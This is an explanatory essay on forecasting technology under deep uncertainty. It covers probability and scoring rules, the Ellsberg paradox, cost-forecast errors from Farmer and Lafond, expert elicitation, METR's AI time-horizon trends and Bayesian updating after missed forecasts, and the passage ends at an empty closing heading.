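# Forecasting technology under deep uncertainty

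## Risk, deep uncertainty and the language of forecasts

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost, and when. Governments rely on these estimates for energy and climate policy, and companies rely on them to decide what to build. Many of the estimates reach decades ahead, and forecasters making them often work under deep uncertainty, meaning that they do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its outcomes are, or which outcomes to consider. The methods for reasoning under deep uncertainty come from economics, statistics, psychology and decision theory. Much of the vocabulary comes from a century-old argument over whether a probability can express every kind of ignorance.

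Direct air capture machines pull carbon dioxide out of ordinary air. A forecaster might be asked, for example, in what year a commercial plant will first do this for less than $100 a tonne.

A forecaster can start by plotting the cost of past plants against the date, or against total capacity built, and extending the line. This works as long as whatever lowered the cost continues to do so. The forecaster can also ask experts, either individually or with the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's answers between them. Experts know things that no data series contains, but it is hard to tell in advance which of them to believe. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study of planning across decades, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s.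 One correctly expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmissions, while another wrongly expected three hours to count as a long day's work.

Simulation models are more explicit. A modeller writes down how energy prices, demand and climate policy affect one another, and a computer works out the consequences, even through long causal chains, though the assumptions are still the modeller's own. Scenario planners write a few stories about the future, usually three or four. Lempert and his co-authors credit this practice with helping Shell respond more nimbly to the fall in oil prices in the early 1980s, because its managers had already thought through a scenario that included one. They also point out that any choice of a handful of stories is arbitrary and will leave out futures that matter.

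### Knight's distinction

Knight (1921) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that businesses make profits because some hazards cannot be pooled. A champagne producer loses some bottles to bursting, but the share that bursts is steady, so the producer adds the loss to the price like any other cost. Fire insurance turns fire losses into a similarly predictable cost by pooling the risks of many building owners. If every business hazard could be handled this way, Knight argued, competition would leave no profit.

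Knight reserved the word "risk" for hazards with measurable odds and used "uncertainty" for the rest. Calculation gives the odds of a die roll, and counting past fires gives the odds that a building will burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because the situation is so nearly unique that it belongs to no group of similar cases. The manufacturer still forms an estimate and an opinion of how good that estimate is, and Knight insisted on keeping those two judgments separate.

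Knight's line between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than later retellings suggest. He allowed every gradation between the insurance table and the wholly unique decision, and doubted that the pure extremes ever occur. A forecaster can always find a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough. For air capture, a forecaster could look up a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in a class of similar past cases. Here it would be the share of energy technologies at this stage that cut their costs by the required factor within twenty years. But the base rate depends on whether the similar cases are solar panels, nuclear reactors or the scrubbers on power-station chimneys, and no table of statistics settles that choice.

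Knight also conceded that when a person faces one isolated case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how they act. They turn their estimate into something like a fraction and treat it as any other probability. His critics' later arguments depended on this concession.

### The three parts of deep uncertainty

Knight's uncertainty concerns missing odds. The definition that Lempert and colleagues gave in 2003 is wider. Deep uncertainty exists, on their account, where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

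- the conceptual models that relate the main driving forces of the future to one another
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

Later writers often extend the last item to cover which outcomes to consider. The phrase "cannot agree on" matters as much as "do not know", because a group may have no shared probability to plan with even when each party holds a firm view.

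All of this applies to the air-capture question. Analysts may disagree about the model. One may think that cost falls with experience, by a fixed percentage each time the total capacity ever built doubles. Another may think that cost depends mainly on the price of energy, and a third that it won't fall much without a new material. Each view requires different data, and no single trend line can represent all three.

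Even if everyone accepts the experience model, they still have to estimate the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling of capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost starts at $600 a tonne and has to fall by a factor of six. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the industry needs about eight doublings, or roughly 250 times the present capacity. If each doubling cuts it by 10 per cent, the industry needs about seventeen, or roughly 130,000 times the present capacity. A modest disagreement about this percentage therefore determines whether the reduction looks like a plausible industrial programme or a near impossibility. Lempert and his co-authors discuss this sort of quantity, writing that scientists might reach a consensus on the probabilities for a physical parameter such as the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, but not on the likelihood that new technology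 will substantially lower the cost of cutting emissions.

Disagreement about values affects what people should do about the date more than it affects the date itself. The government of a low-lying island state may see cheap carbon capture as a rescue, while an environmental campaigner may see it as an excuse to burn more oil. The wider reading of the definition does affect the forecast. If another method of removing carbon turns out to be far cheaper, the plant may never be built, and a forecaster who listed only "early", "late" and "very late" will have omitted that outcome.

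### Stating a forecast in numbers

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. A forecaster who gives a credence of 0.2 to "a plant will beat $100 a tonne before 2035" thinks this is as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, 20 of which are red.

A credence applies to a single statement. To forecast a date, a forecaster needs a forecast distribution, which spreads the probability over all the values the date might take. Suppose it puts 10 per cent on dates up to 2032, 50 per cent on dates up to 2045 and 90 per cent on dates up to 2080, with the last 10 per cent on later years and on "never". The median is 2045, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The spread is the distance between a low and a high point of the distribution, here the 48 years between the 10 per cent and 90 per cent marks. The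 tails are the thin ends beyond those marks. Two forecasters who share a median of 2045 can still disagree about most practical questions if one has a spread of ten years and the other has a spread of fifty.

New evidence should move these numbers, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of the probability that a statement is true to the probability that it is false:

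odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the statement is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Now a pilot plant meets its cost target. The forecaster judges that this had a 60 per cent chance if the industry is on course for $100 by 2035, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. The ratio of those chances is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4 and the credence to 3/7, or about 0.43.

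Two people can apply the rule correctly and still disagree about the inputs. A colleague who starts from the same 0.2 may believe that subsidised pilot plants nearly always meet their announced targets, and put the two chances at 60 and 50 per cent. The ratio is then 1.2, and the credence rises only to 0.23. The two people have different models of how pilot plants relate to commercial ones, so they draw different conclusions from the same news.

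A forecaster's probabilities have to be judged over a long record, because a single outcome cannot show whether a credence of 0.2 was right or wrong. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events they give a 20 per cent chance occur. Knight had already suggested that, where similar situations are lacking, people can group one person's judgments across many situations and form a view of that person's capacity to judge. This is difficult for long-range forecasting because the record builds up slowly. A forecaster may have hundreds of settled forecasts made one year ahead and none made twenty years ahead, and skill over one year does not necessarily carry over to twenty.

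Calibration alone is also too easy. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives 30 per cent every morning will be well calibrated and of no help to anyone packing for a trip. Scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known, reward forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones as well. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores

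(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

and would have scored 0.49 had the event not happened. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so that higher is better. The same forecast scores

ln 0.7 = −0.36

and would have scored ln 0.3, or −1.20, had the event not happened.

Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from reporting 0.7, and a worse score of 0.30 from rounding up to 1. The choice between the rules matters for forecasts of rare and drastic outcomes because they penalize extreme errors differently. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which is the worst possible but still finite. The log score for the same forecast is minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

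### Possible, plausible, probable

Forecasters have to distinguish between "possible", "probable" and "plausible", which people often use loosely in ordinary speech. For forecasting purposes, a statement is possible if it is consistent with what people know, and probable if it deserves a high credence. "Plausible" falls somewhere between the two, and writers differ about where. In scenario planning, as Lempert and colleagues describe it, a story is plausible if each event follows from those before it and nobody can prove the story impossible, even if some participants consider it exceedingly unlikely.

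A future counts as possible if nothing now known excludes it. This is a low bar, so moving a future from "impossible" to "possible" does not establish how probable it is. For example, a chemist could announce next month a material that brings the cost of air capture under $100 a tonne within a year, but a sensible forecaster might give this one chance in a thousand. There are also degrees of possibility, since failing to find an obstacle is weaker evidence than showing that something can be done.

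### Bets and urns

One school, which usually calls itself Bayesian, holds that every forecaster has a probability to give, even under deep uncertainty. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea independently around 1930, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known form in 1954. On this view, a forecaster's probability, or credence, can be found from how he or she would price a ticket that pays $1 if a plant gets below $100 a tonne before 2035. There is some price at which the forecaster would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 20 cents, the forecaster's credence is 0.2, even if he or she says the matter is unknowable.

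Prices that break the laws of probability can guarantee a loss. Someone who pays 60 cents for that ticket, and another 60 cents for one that pays if no plant makes it, has spent $1.20 to collect exactly $1. Savage went further and showed that anyone whose choices satisfy seven postulates behaves as though maximising expected utility (expected value, with each outcome valued by how much the person wants it) under a single set of probabilities. On this view Knight's distinction is unnecessary, because people's actions reveal their probabilities. Knight himself had granted as much for the single case. He agreed that a person forced to bet on an urn with red and black balls in unknown numbers would have to treat the colours as equally likely.

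The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND. He imagined two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in a proportion unknown to the player. The player chooses an urn to draw from and wins $100 if the ball is red. Most people Ellsberg asked preferred the urn with the known mix. When he offered the same prize for drawing a black ball instead, most again preferred that urn.

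No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is consistent with both answers. Someone who prefers the known urn whether betting on red or on black is treating each colour as less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown urn. But every ball in that urn is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Ellsberg put his questions to colleagues at seminars, as hypothetical choices with no money at stake. He wanted to know whether competent people would stand by such choices once they had seen the conflict with Savage's postulates, so these colleagues were a suitable audience, though their answers would be worthless as a survey of the public. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to the postulates. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tended to break them, felt guilty and went back to his analysis. Savage himself broke them and had not changed his mind when Ellsberg last tested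 him. Ellsberg described the pattern as deliberate and orderly. In his account, people do not expect the worst, but they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates. A minority preferred the unknown urn, and he thought them no less reasonable. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* recounts that people in later laboratory experiments also departed from the normative theory.

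People treat unknown odds differently from known ones, but Raiffa thought they could be persuaded not to. His argument uses Ellsberg's other urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Raiffa used a fair coin to choose between bets. In one package, heads means a bet on red and tails a bet on "black or yellow". In the other, heads means a bet on black and tails a bet on "red or yellow". Whatever ball is drawn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer an even chance. Yet the typical player prefers each half of the first package to the matching half of the second. Raiffa thought this exposed a confusion that a careful person would want to correct. Ellsberg replied that either the coin had changed the problem, or the preference that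 Raiffa found compelling in the new problem was not compelling.

The two sides can agree on the facts. A Bayesian can accept every experimental result and still classify the behaviour as a mistake, like an error in arithmetic. Someone on Ellsberg's side can accept that a forecaster, if pressed, will name a price for the air-capture ticket, but deny that the price reflects everything the forecaster believes. They disagree about whether someone with a credence of 0.2 about air capture should accept the same bets on it as on drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls out of 100. Some theorists who reject this equivalence replace the single number with a range of probabilities, and some planners look for decisions that are sound without a single probability.

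## How wide a technology forecast should be

A forecaster who has settled on a median still has to choose the spread. One way is to apply the same forecasting method to past periods and measure how far its forecasts were from the actual outcomes. If its ten-year forecasts were typically off by a factor of two, a new ten-year forecast needs a spread at least that large.

Farmer and Lafond did this for technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene, solar modules, beer and milk, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They wanted to study improving technologies, so they dropped 13 with no statistically significant fall in cost, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Costs for the other 53 fell at very different rates: about 40 per cent a year for transistors, about 10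 per cent for solar modules and about 2 per cent for milk.

### Two sources of error

Costs tend to fall by percentages, so Farmer and Lafond worked with the logarithm of cost. The usual approach fits a straight line to the logarithm and treats each year's departure from the line as temporary. They assumed instead that departures last:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock is a random number that averages zero. Its typical size, the standard deviation K, differs between technologies. Statisticians call this process a random walk with drift. After an upward shock, costs resume their fall from the higher level and do not return to the old trend line.

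To make a forecast, one takes the latest cost and extends it at the average drift in the record. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will keep arriving, and over a horizon of h years their variances add up to hK². Past shocks have also distorted the estimate of the drift. If the record contains m yearly changes, that estimate has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster applies the same mistaken drift in every one of the h years, the variance it adds to the forecast is h²K²/m. The forecaster has to estimate K too, which brings in a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). In units of the estimated K², the expected squared error is

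(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The first term in the second bracket remains however much data is collected. The second term shrinks as the record gets longer, and it is larger than the first whenever the forecast horizon is longer than the record. For a forecast 17 years ahead, the whole expression is about 150 if the record contains five past changes and about 27 if it contains 33.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date using only the data up to that date. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted.

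They attributed the difference to shocks in neighbouring years tending to have the same sign, so that runs of good or bad years carry costs further than independent shocks would. To allow for this, they replaced h + h²/m with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(h + h²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

where θ is the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next. Setting θ to zero gives back the original expression. A single value of 0.63 for all the technologies matched the errors closely at nearly every horizon. They picked 0.63 because it matched, though, and the values estimated from individual records averaged only about 0.25. The overall size of the corrected errors is therefore no independent success. The way the errors grow is better evidence, since adjusting one number could easily have failed to produce a fit at twenty horizons at once.

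The selection of technologies also involved some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would fail that test. This probably makes the measured errors too small. Faults in the data increase them. The price of a television set, for example, does not account for improvements in the picture, and Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner data would reduce the errors.

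### Solar modules in 2030

Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The record had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. At that drift, the log cost should fall by 1.7 over the 17 years to 2030. This divides the cost by about 5.5 and gives a median forecast of $0.15 per watt.

For the spread, h + h²/m is 17 + 8.8, or 25.8. With θ at 0.63 the corrected expression gives 47.4. (With 33 changes the factor for estimating K is close to 1, and Farmer and Lafond left it out.) The standard deviation of the forecast log cost is then

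0.15 × √47.4 = 1.03

A 90 per cent range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median. That is 1.70 in log cost, or a factor of about 5.5, so the range runs from about 3 cents to about 82 cents. The upper end happens to be the 2013 price, so the forecast gives a 5 per cent chance, the same figure Farmer and Lafond report, that modules will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. If the shocks were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.76 and that chance would be between 1 and 2 per cent, but the median would be the same.

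Solar modules have a longer record than most technologies in the data, but their costs strayed far from the trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimate of K and widened the forecast range. The formula does not work with three or fewer yearly changes, and an industry with only a few commercial plants, such as direct air capture, has little more data than that.

### Experts and trend lines

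Experts are often the only source of information about a technology that new, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Analysts usually consult them by expert elicitation, a structured survey in which each expert gives a range of values with probabilities attached. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared elicited forecasts with those of simple models. For six energy technologies, they collected or generated forecasts from various past years and checked them against actual costs in 2019. Some of the models extrapolated the trend in cost over time, as Farmer and Lafond did. Others used the experience model, which extrapolates the trend in cost against the total amount ever built.

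The 2019 costs fell within the models' ranges much more often than within the experts' ranges, and the models' medians were closer to the actual costs. In the team's forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same fault in the wider literature, where outcomes too often fall outside experts' ranges.

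The forecasts in the 2019 comparison also erred mostly in one direction, with both experts and models underestimating progress in almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent collection of energy cost data, reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

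These six technologies are not enough reason to lower every cost forecast. They went through the same years under many of the same policies, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Other forecasts have been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, and in their own hindcasts progress at horizons beyond eleven years tended to be slightly slower than predicted. A forecaster who can't tell whether costs will fall faster or slower than predicted has better reason to widen the range than to shift it.

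Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In a check against the past costs of concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. Three technologies are a small test, but the method gives a forecaster of air capture a stated reason for choosing one class of similar cases over another.

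### The record at twenty years and more

Cost forecasts produce a number that somebody can check, but most long-range technology forecasts are statements that something will exist by a certain year. The best-known collection is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade the list. The panel judged fewer than half the forecasts to be good and timely. The share was about 80 per cent in computers and communication, and 50 per cent or less in every other field. The judges rated "pervasive business use of computers" highly and gave their lowest marks to human hibernation.

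A hit rate shows whether forecasters were overconfident only if they stated their confidence, which Kahn and Wiener nearly did. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they probably meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 would come true. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that could be as high as five to one, so they must have given items on the main list more than an 83 per cent chance. If they had put 0.9 on each of the 100 forecasts and 45 came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 to everything.

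Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much more encouraging result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They extracted 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army technologists to rate each from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as true if some country had a working, tested system by 2020, even if no army had adopted it. The average rating was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

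That 0.76 depends on several decisions about what to count. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess. They removed qualifiers, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a flat prediction, so the score cannot be compared with how confident the forecasters were. They did not count important technologies that all five works had missed, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. Some forecasts on the list also directly contradict each other. One author expected a high-power laser on a combat aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on any ground or air platform.

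The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of forecasts. *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than others and that accuracy fell as the horizon grew. Only 14 per cent of forecasts with horizons of eleven years or more succeeded. But the study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2020, that means between 2011 and 2029. If the predicted system arrived in 1998, the forecast would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's. The study also found that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Part of the gap between its 14 per cent and Kott and Perconti's 76 per cent may therefore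 exist because the two studies asked different questions.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that showed how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, and concluded that he could learn very little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and its truth depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison, such as a poll of educated people at the time, so nobody can say whether the successful forecasts were difficult to make. In most cases no one seems to have planned to check the results.

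The record of past forecasts is even harder to use because people remember and reprint the ones that came true. The press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about 2014 as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti know of no study that counted his hits and misses. Critics of forecasting can collect famous failures just as easily.

Albright found forecasts about information technology more reliable than those about physical machinery, as did Kott and Perconti, even though Farmer and Lafond found that the fastest-improving technologies also have the largest shocks. This may be because even a large shock moves the date of a milestone only slightly when costs are falling fast. Dividing the typical shock by the drift converts an error in cost into an error in time, which is about half a year for transistors (0.24 ÷ 0.50) and four years for aluminium smelting (0.08 ÷ 0.02). If so, a forecast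 of when a slow-moving technology will reach some target needs a wider spread in years than the same forecast for a fast one.

### When the model is in doubt

Each of the calculated ranges above depends on a model. Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for shocks and for a badly estimated drift, but it assumes that the drift is constant. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the cost of splitting water to make hydrogen, shows that defensible models can give materially different projections even when the percentage saved per doubling is identical. For example, costs might fall with the total number of machines built worldwide, or separately for each region or type of machine.

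A second model may not reveal a forecast's error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on how cost changes over time with forecasts based on how it changes with cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

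Measurements of AI systems provide a case where the models disagree openly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before an AI system fails at it half the time. Its estimates of this length, which METR calls the time horizon, have risen roughly exponentially. The speed depends on where the fit begins. In METR's January 2026 results, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The top model at that point, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, or 320 minutes, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum summary that also gives the doubling time since 2023. Extending each trend for a year from 320 minutes gives:

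| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Time horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 92 hours |

The first and last forecasts differ by a factor of nearly five after only one year. Error bars around either trend would not account for this gap. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that its confidence intervals describe how likely the same estimate would be with an entirely new set of tasks. If METR could test every system on a million tasks, this source of error would almost vanish. One interval would narrow around an estimate of about 196 days and the other around about 89, but the forecasts would be as far apart as before. They differ because the two fits are based on different assumptions about whether progress changed speed in 2024.

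The choice of tasks also adds error. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. Starting from the same 320 minutes, that pace leads to about 54 hours after a year, compared with 92 hours at the new set's pace. The new set made the trend line steeper because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for the more recent GPT-5 by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

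Farmer and Lafond's errors fell as they used more past data. They present results for up to 16 yearly changes and found much the same pattern up to 35, though only five technologies had records that long. This favours fitting the trend to the full record unless there is a specific reason to think the process has changed. The reason usually given is the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, offers this as one interpretation of the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, accepts the speed-up but expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speed-up to developers rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts, and expects the effect to fade once this takes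 up a sizable fraction of their computing budgets. If so, both the full-record trend and the faster recent trend are wrong for a forecast of several years.

So far, newer measurements favour the faster trends. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that tracks the results, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, after METR corrected its first estimate of about 14.5 hours. Going from 320 minutes to 12 hours would take about 229 days at the slow pace and 104 days at the fast one, but Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5. An early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly reached at least 16 hours.

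However, these readings are too close to the limit of what METR can measure to establish the current pace. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. For the current tasks, 16 hours is near the top of the measurable range. Forecasts of 19 hours and 92 hours are both beyond that range, so METR would need longer tasks to find out which was closer. Until then, a forecaster who takes both trends seriously can assign each a probability and mix the two forecast distributions, which produces a wider range than either trend would justify alone.

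## How a failed forecast should change a view

A forecaster who has combined two models into one forecast has to change their weights as results come in. When an event doesn't happen on time, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the miss, then rescales the weights to add up to one, so the model that made the miss less probable loses weight to the other.

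### Two models and a deadline

Suppose a forecaster has two models of when a technology will arrive. A narrow model gives a 90 per cent chance of arrival within five years, and a broad model gives 30 per cent. The forecaster has a credence of 0.8 in the narrow model and 0.2 in the broad one, so the combined chance of arrival within five years is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

Five years pass and nothing arrives. The chance of this was 10 per cent on the narrow model and 70 per cent on the broad one, so the odds on the broad model rise sevenfold, from 1:4 to 7:4. This is a credence of 7/11, or about 0.64.

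If both models had given 90 per cent, the miss would have been more surprising but would not have changed the credences. The final credences also depend on the starting ones. A forecaster who began with a credence of only 0.02 in the broad model would end with 0.125 and could still reasonably favour the narrow one. Even a correct model that gives 90 per cent chances will miss one time in ten.

The forecaster can update before the deadline. Suppose, for simplicity, that each model gives a constant chance of arrival in any year, given no arrival before it, of about 37 per cent for the narrow model and 7 per cent for the broad one. Each year without an arrival then multiplies the odds on the broad model by about 1.48. Over five such years, the credence in the broad model rises from 0.20 to 0.27, 0.35, 0.45, 0.54 and finally 0.64.

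On this assumption, neither model's forecast of the remaining wait changes as time passes. The combined forecast changes only because credence moves from one model to the other:

| Further wait | Forecast at the start | Forecast after five years without arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 78% | 52% |
| 5 to 10 years | 11% | 17% |
| 10 to 15 years | 4% | 10% |
| More than 15 years | 7% | 22% |

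The median wait grows from about two years to four and a half, and the 90th percentile grows more, from about 11 years to 26.

If the technology does arrive within five years, the ratio is 3 in favour of the narrow model (0.9 ÷ 0.3), and the credence in it rises from 0.8 to 0.92. This is a smaller change than the fall to 0.36 after a miss, because the forecaster was expecting an arrival. Weighted by their chances, the two results average out at the original credence:

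0.78 × 0.92 + 0.22 × 0.36 = 0.80

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who expects, on average, to be more confident next year should be more confident now.

The exact date of arrival gives more information than whether the technology met the deadline. An arrival in the first year would raise the credence in the narrow model to 0.96, but an arrival in the fifth year would raise it only to 0.82, because a wait of more than four years was unlikely under that model. These credences still matter after the technology arrives if the forecaster uses the same models for the next milestone. If the models again give 90 and 30 per cent, the combined chance of reaching that milestone within five years is 85 per cent after a success and 52 per cent after a miss.

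### Why one surprise can widen a forecast

The miss left the forecaster less certain about the date than before. Evidence does reduce uncertainty on average, but one result can increase it. The law of total variance explains why. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and the law relates the variance before some evidence to the variance after it:

variance now = expected variance after the evidence + variance of the revised mean

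The last term cannot be negative, so the expected variance after the evidence cannot be greater than the variance now. But this is an average over all possible results, and the variance after a particular result may be greater than it is now.

In the two-model example, the arrival date starts with a variance of about 66, which is a standard deviation of 8.1 years. The technology has a 78 per cent chance of arriving within five years, in which case the forecaster knows the date and the variance is zero. If it does not arrive, which has a 22 per cent chance, the variance rises to 159, a standard deviation of 12.6 years. The expected variance after five years is 0.22 × 159, or 35, about half the starting variance.

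Forecasts of dates often behave like this because they have a long tail of late outcomes. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty about when AI will automate coding. One of its forecasters replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily rise if automation came to look further away. Computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly further into the future, so the later dates are more spread out.

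Widening a forecast range once is not a sign of a mistake. But if a forecaster widens the range after nearly every result, the original range was probably too narrow.

### Which assumption failed

The narrow and broad models were each either right or wrong as a whole. But most forecasts rest on several assumptions, and a miss shows only that at least one of them was wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in the early twentieth century that experiments always test hypotheses in groups.

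Consider a forecast that AI will automate a certain programming job by a certain year, based on METR's time horizons. The forecast assumes that the time horizon will keep doubling at the same pace (the trend), that a system with a certain time horizon can do the job (the link), and that results on METR's tasks reflect what systems can do at work (the measure). Suppose the forecaster's credence is 0.9 in the trend, 0.7 in the link and 0.9 in the measure. Suppose also that the three are independent and that the job is automated on time only if all of them hold. The chance of success is then

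0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.57

and the chance of a miss is 0.43. After a miss, the credence that the link was wrong is 0.3 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.69. For the trend and for the measure it is 0.1 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.23. (These add up to more than 1 because several assumptions can fail together.) A colleague who started with 0.7 in the trend and 0.9 in the link would have given the same chance of success, but would now mostly blame the trend. After the same miss, one of them still expects rapid progress on METR's tasks and the other does not.

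People do disagree this much about the link. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that automating coding requires a time horizon of about 125 years of human work, while a commenter on the group's blog thought a month might be enough. The two figures differ by a factor of 1,500, or between ten and eleven doublings. At METR's fast and slow doubling times of 89 and 196 days, that moves the date by 2.6 or 5.7 years. Another commenter questioned the measure because METR had mostly tested systems with basic, general-purpose tools, and better tools might let the same system complete longer tasks. The group agreed that this was a valid concern but said METR had since tried other tools, and the results had made METR somewhat more confident in its own tools.

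A forecaster can make the blame easier to assign by registering a separate forecast for each assumption before the results are in. For the programming job, these might be:

- **Trend:** the longest time horizon METR reports will pass a stated length by a stated date.
- **Link:** within six months of a system reaching that length, a named group of companies will give it a stated share of the job.
- **Measure:** on a new set of tasks taken from real work, the same system's time horizon will be within a factor of two of METR's figure.

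If the job is not automated but the trend forecast comes true, the credence that the link was wrong rises from 0.69 to 0.81. If the measure forecast also comes true, the link must have been wrong. Some of these forecasts resolve years before the main one, so the forecaster can start correcting sooner. Another commenter on the blog asked the group for such forecasts, describing them as "smaller testable milestones", with a record of what each named forecaster had predicted.

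Registration also makes it harder to blame a convenient assumption afterwards, as experts defending a failed forecast often do. It works best if the forecaster also writes down what the rival models predict, because a result that every model made equally likely cannot support one over another. Registration does not entirely remove the Duhem problem, because the link forecast cannot be graded if no system ever reaches the stated length, and each of the smaller forecasts has its own assumptions.

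### When the right answer was not on the list

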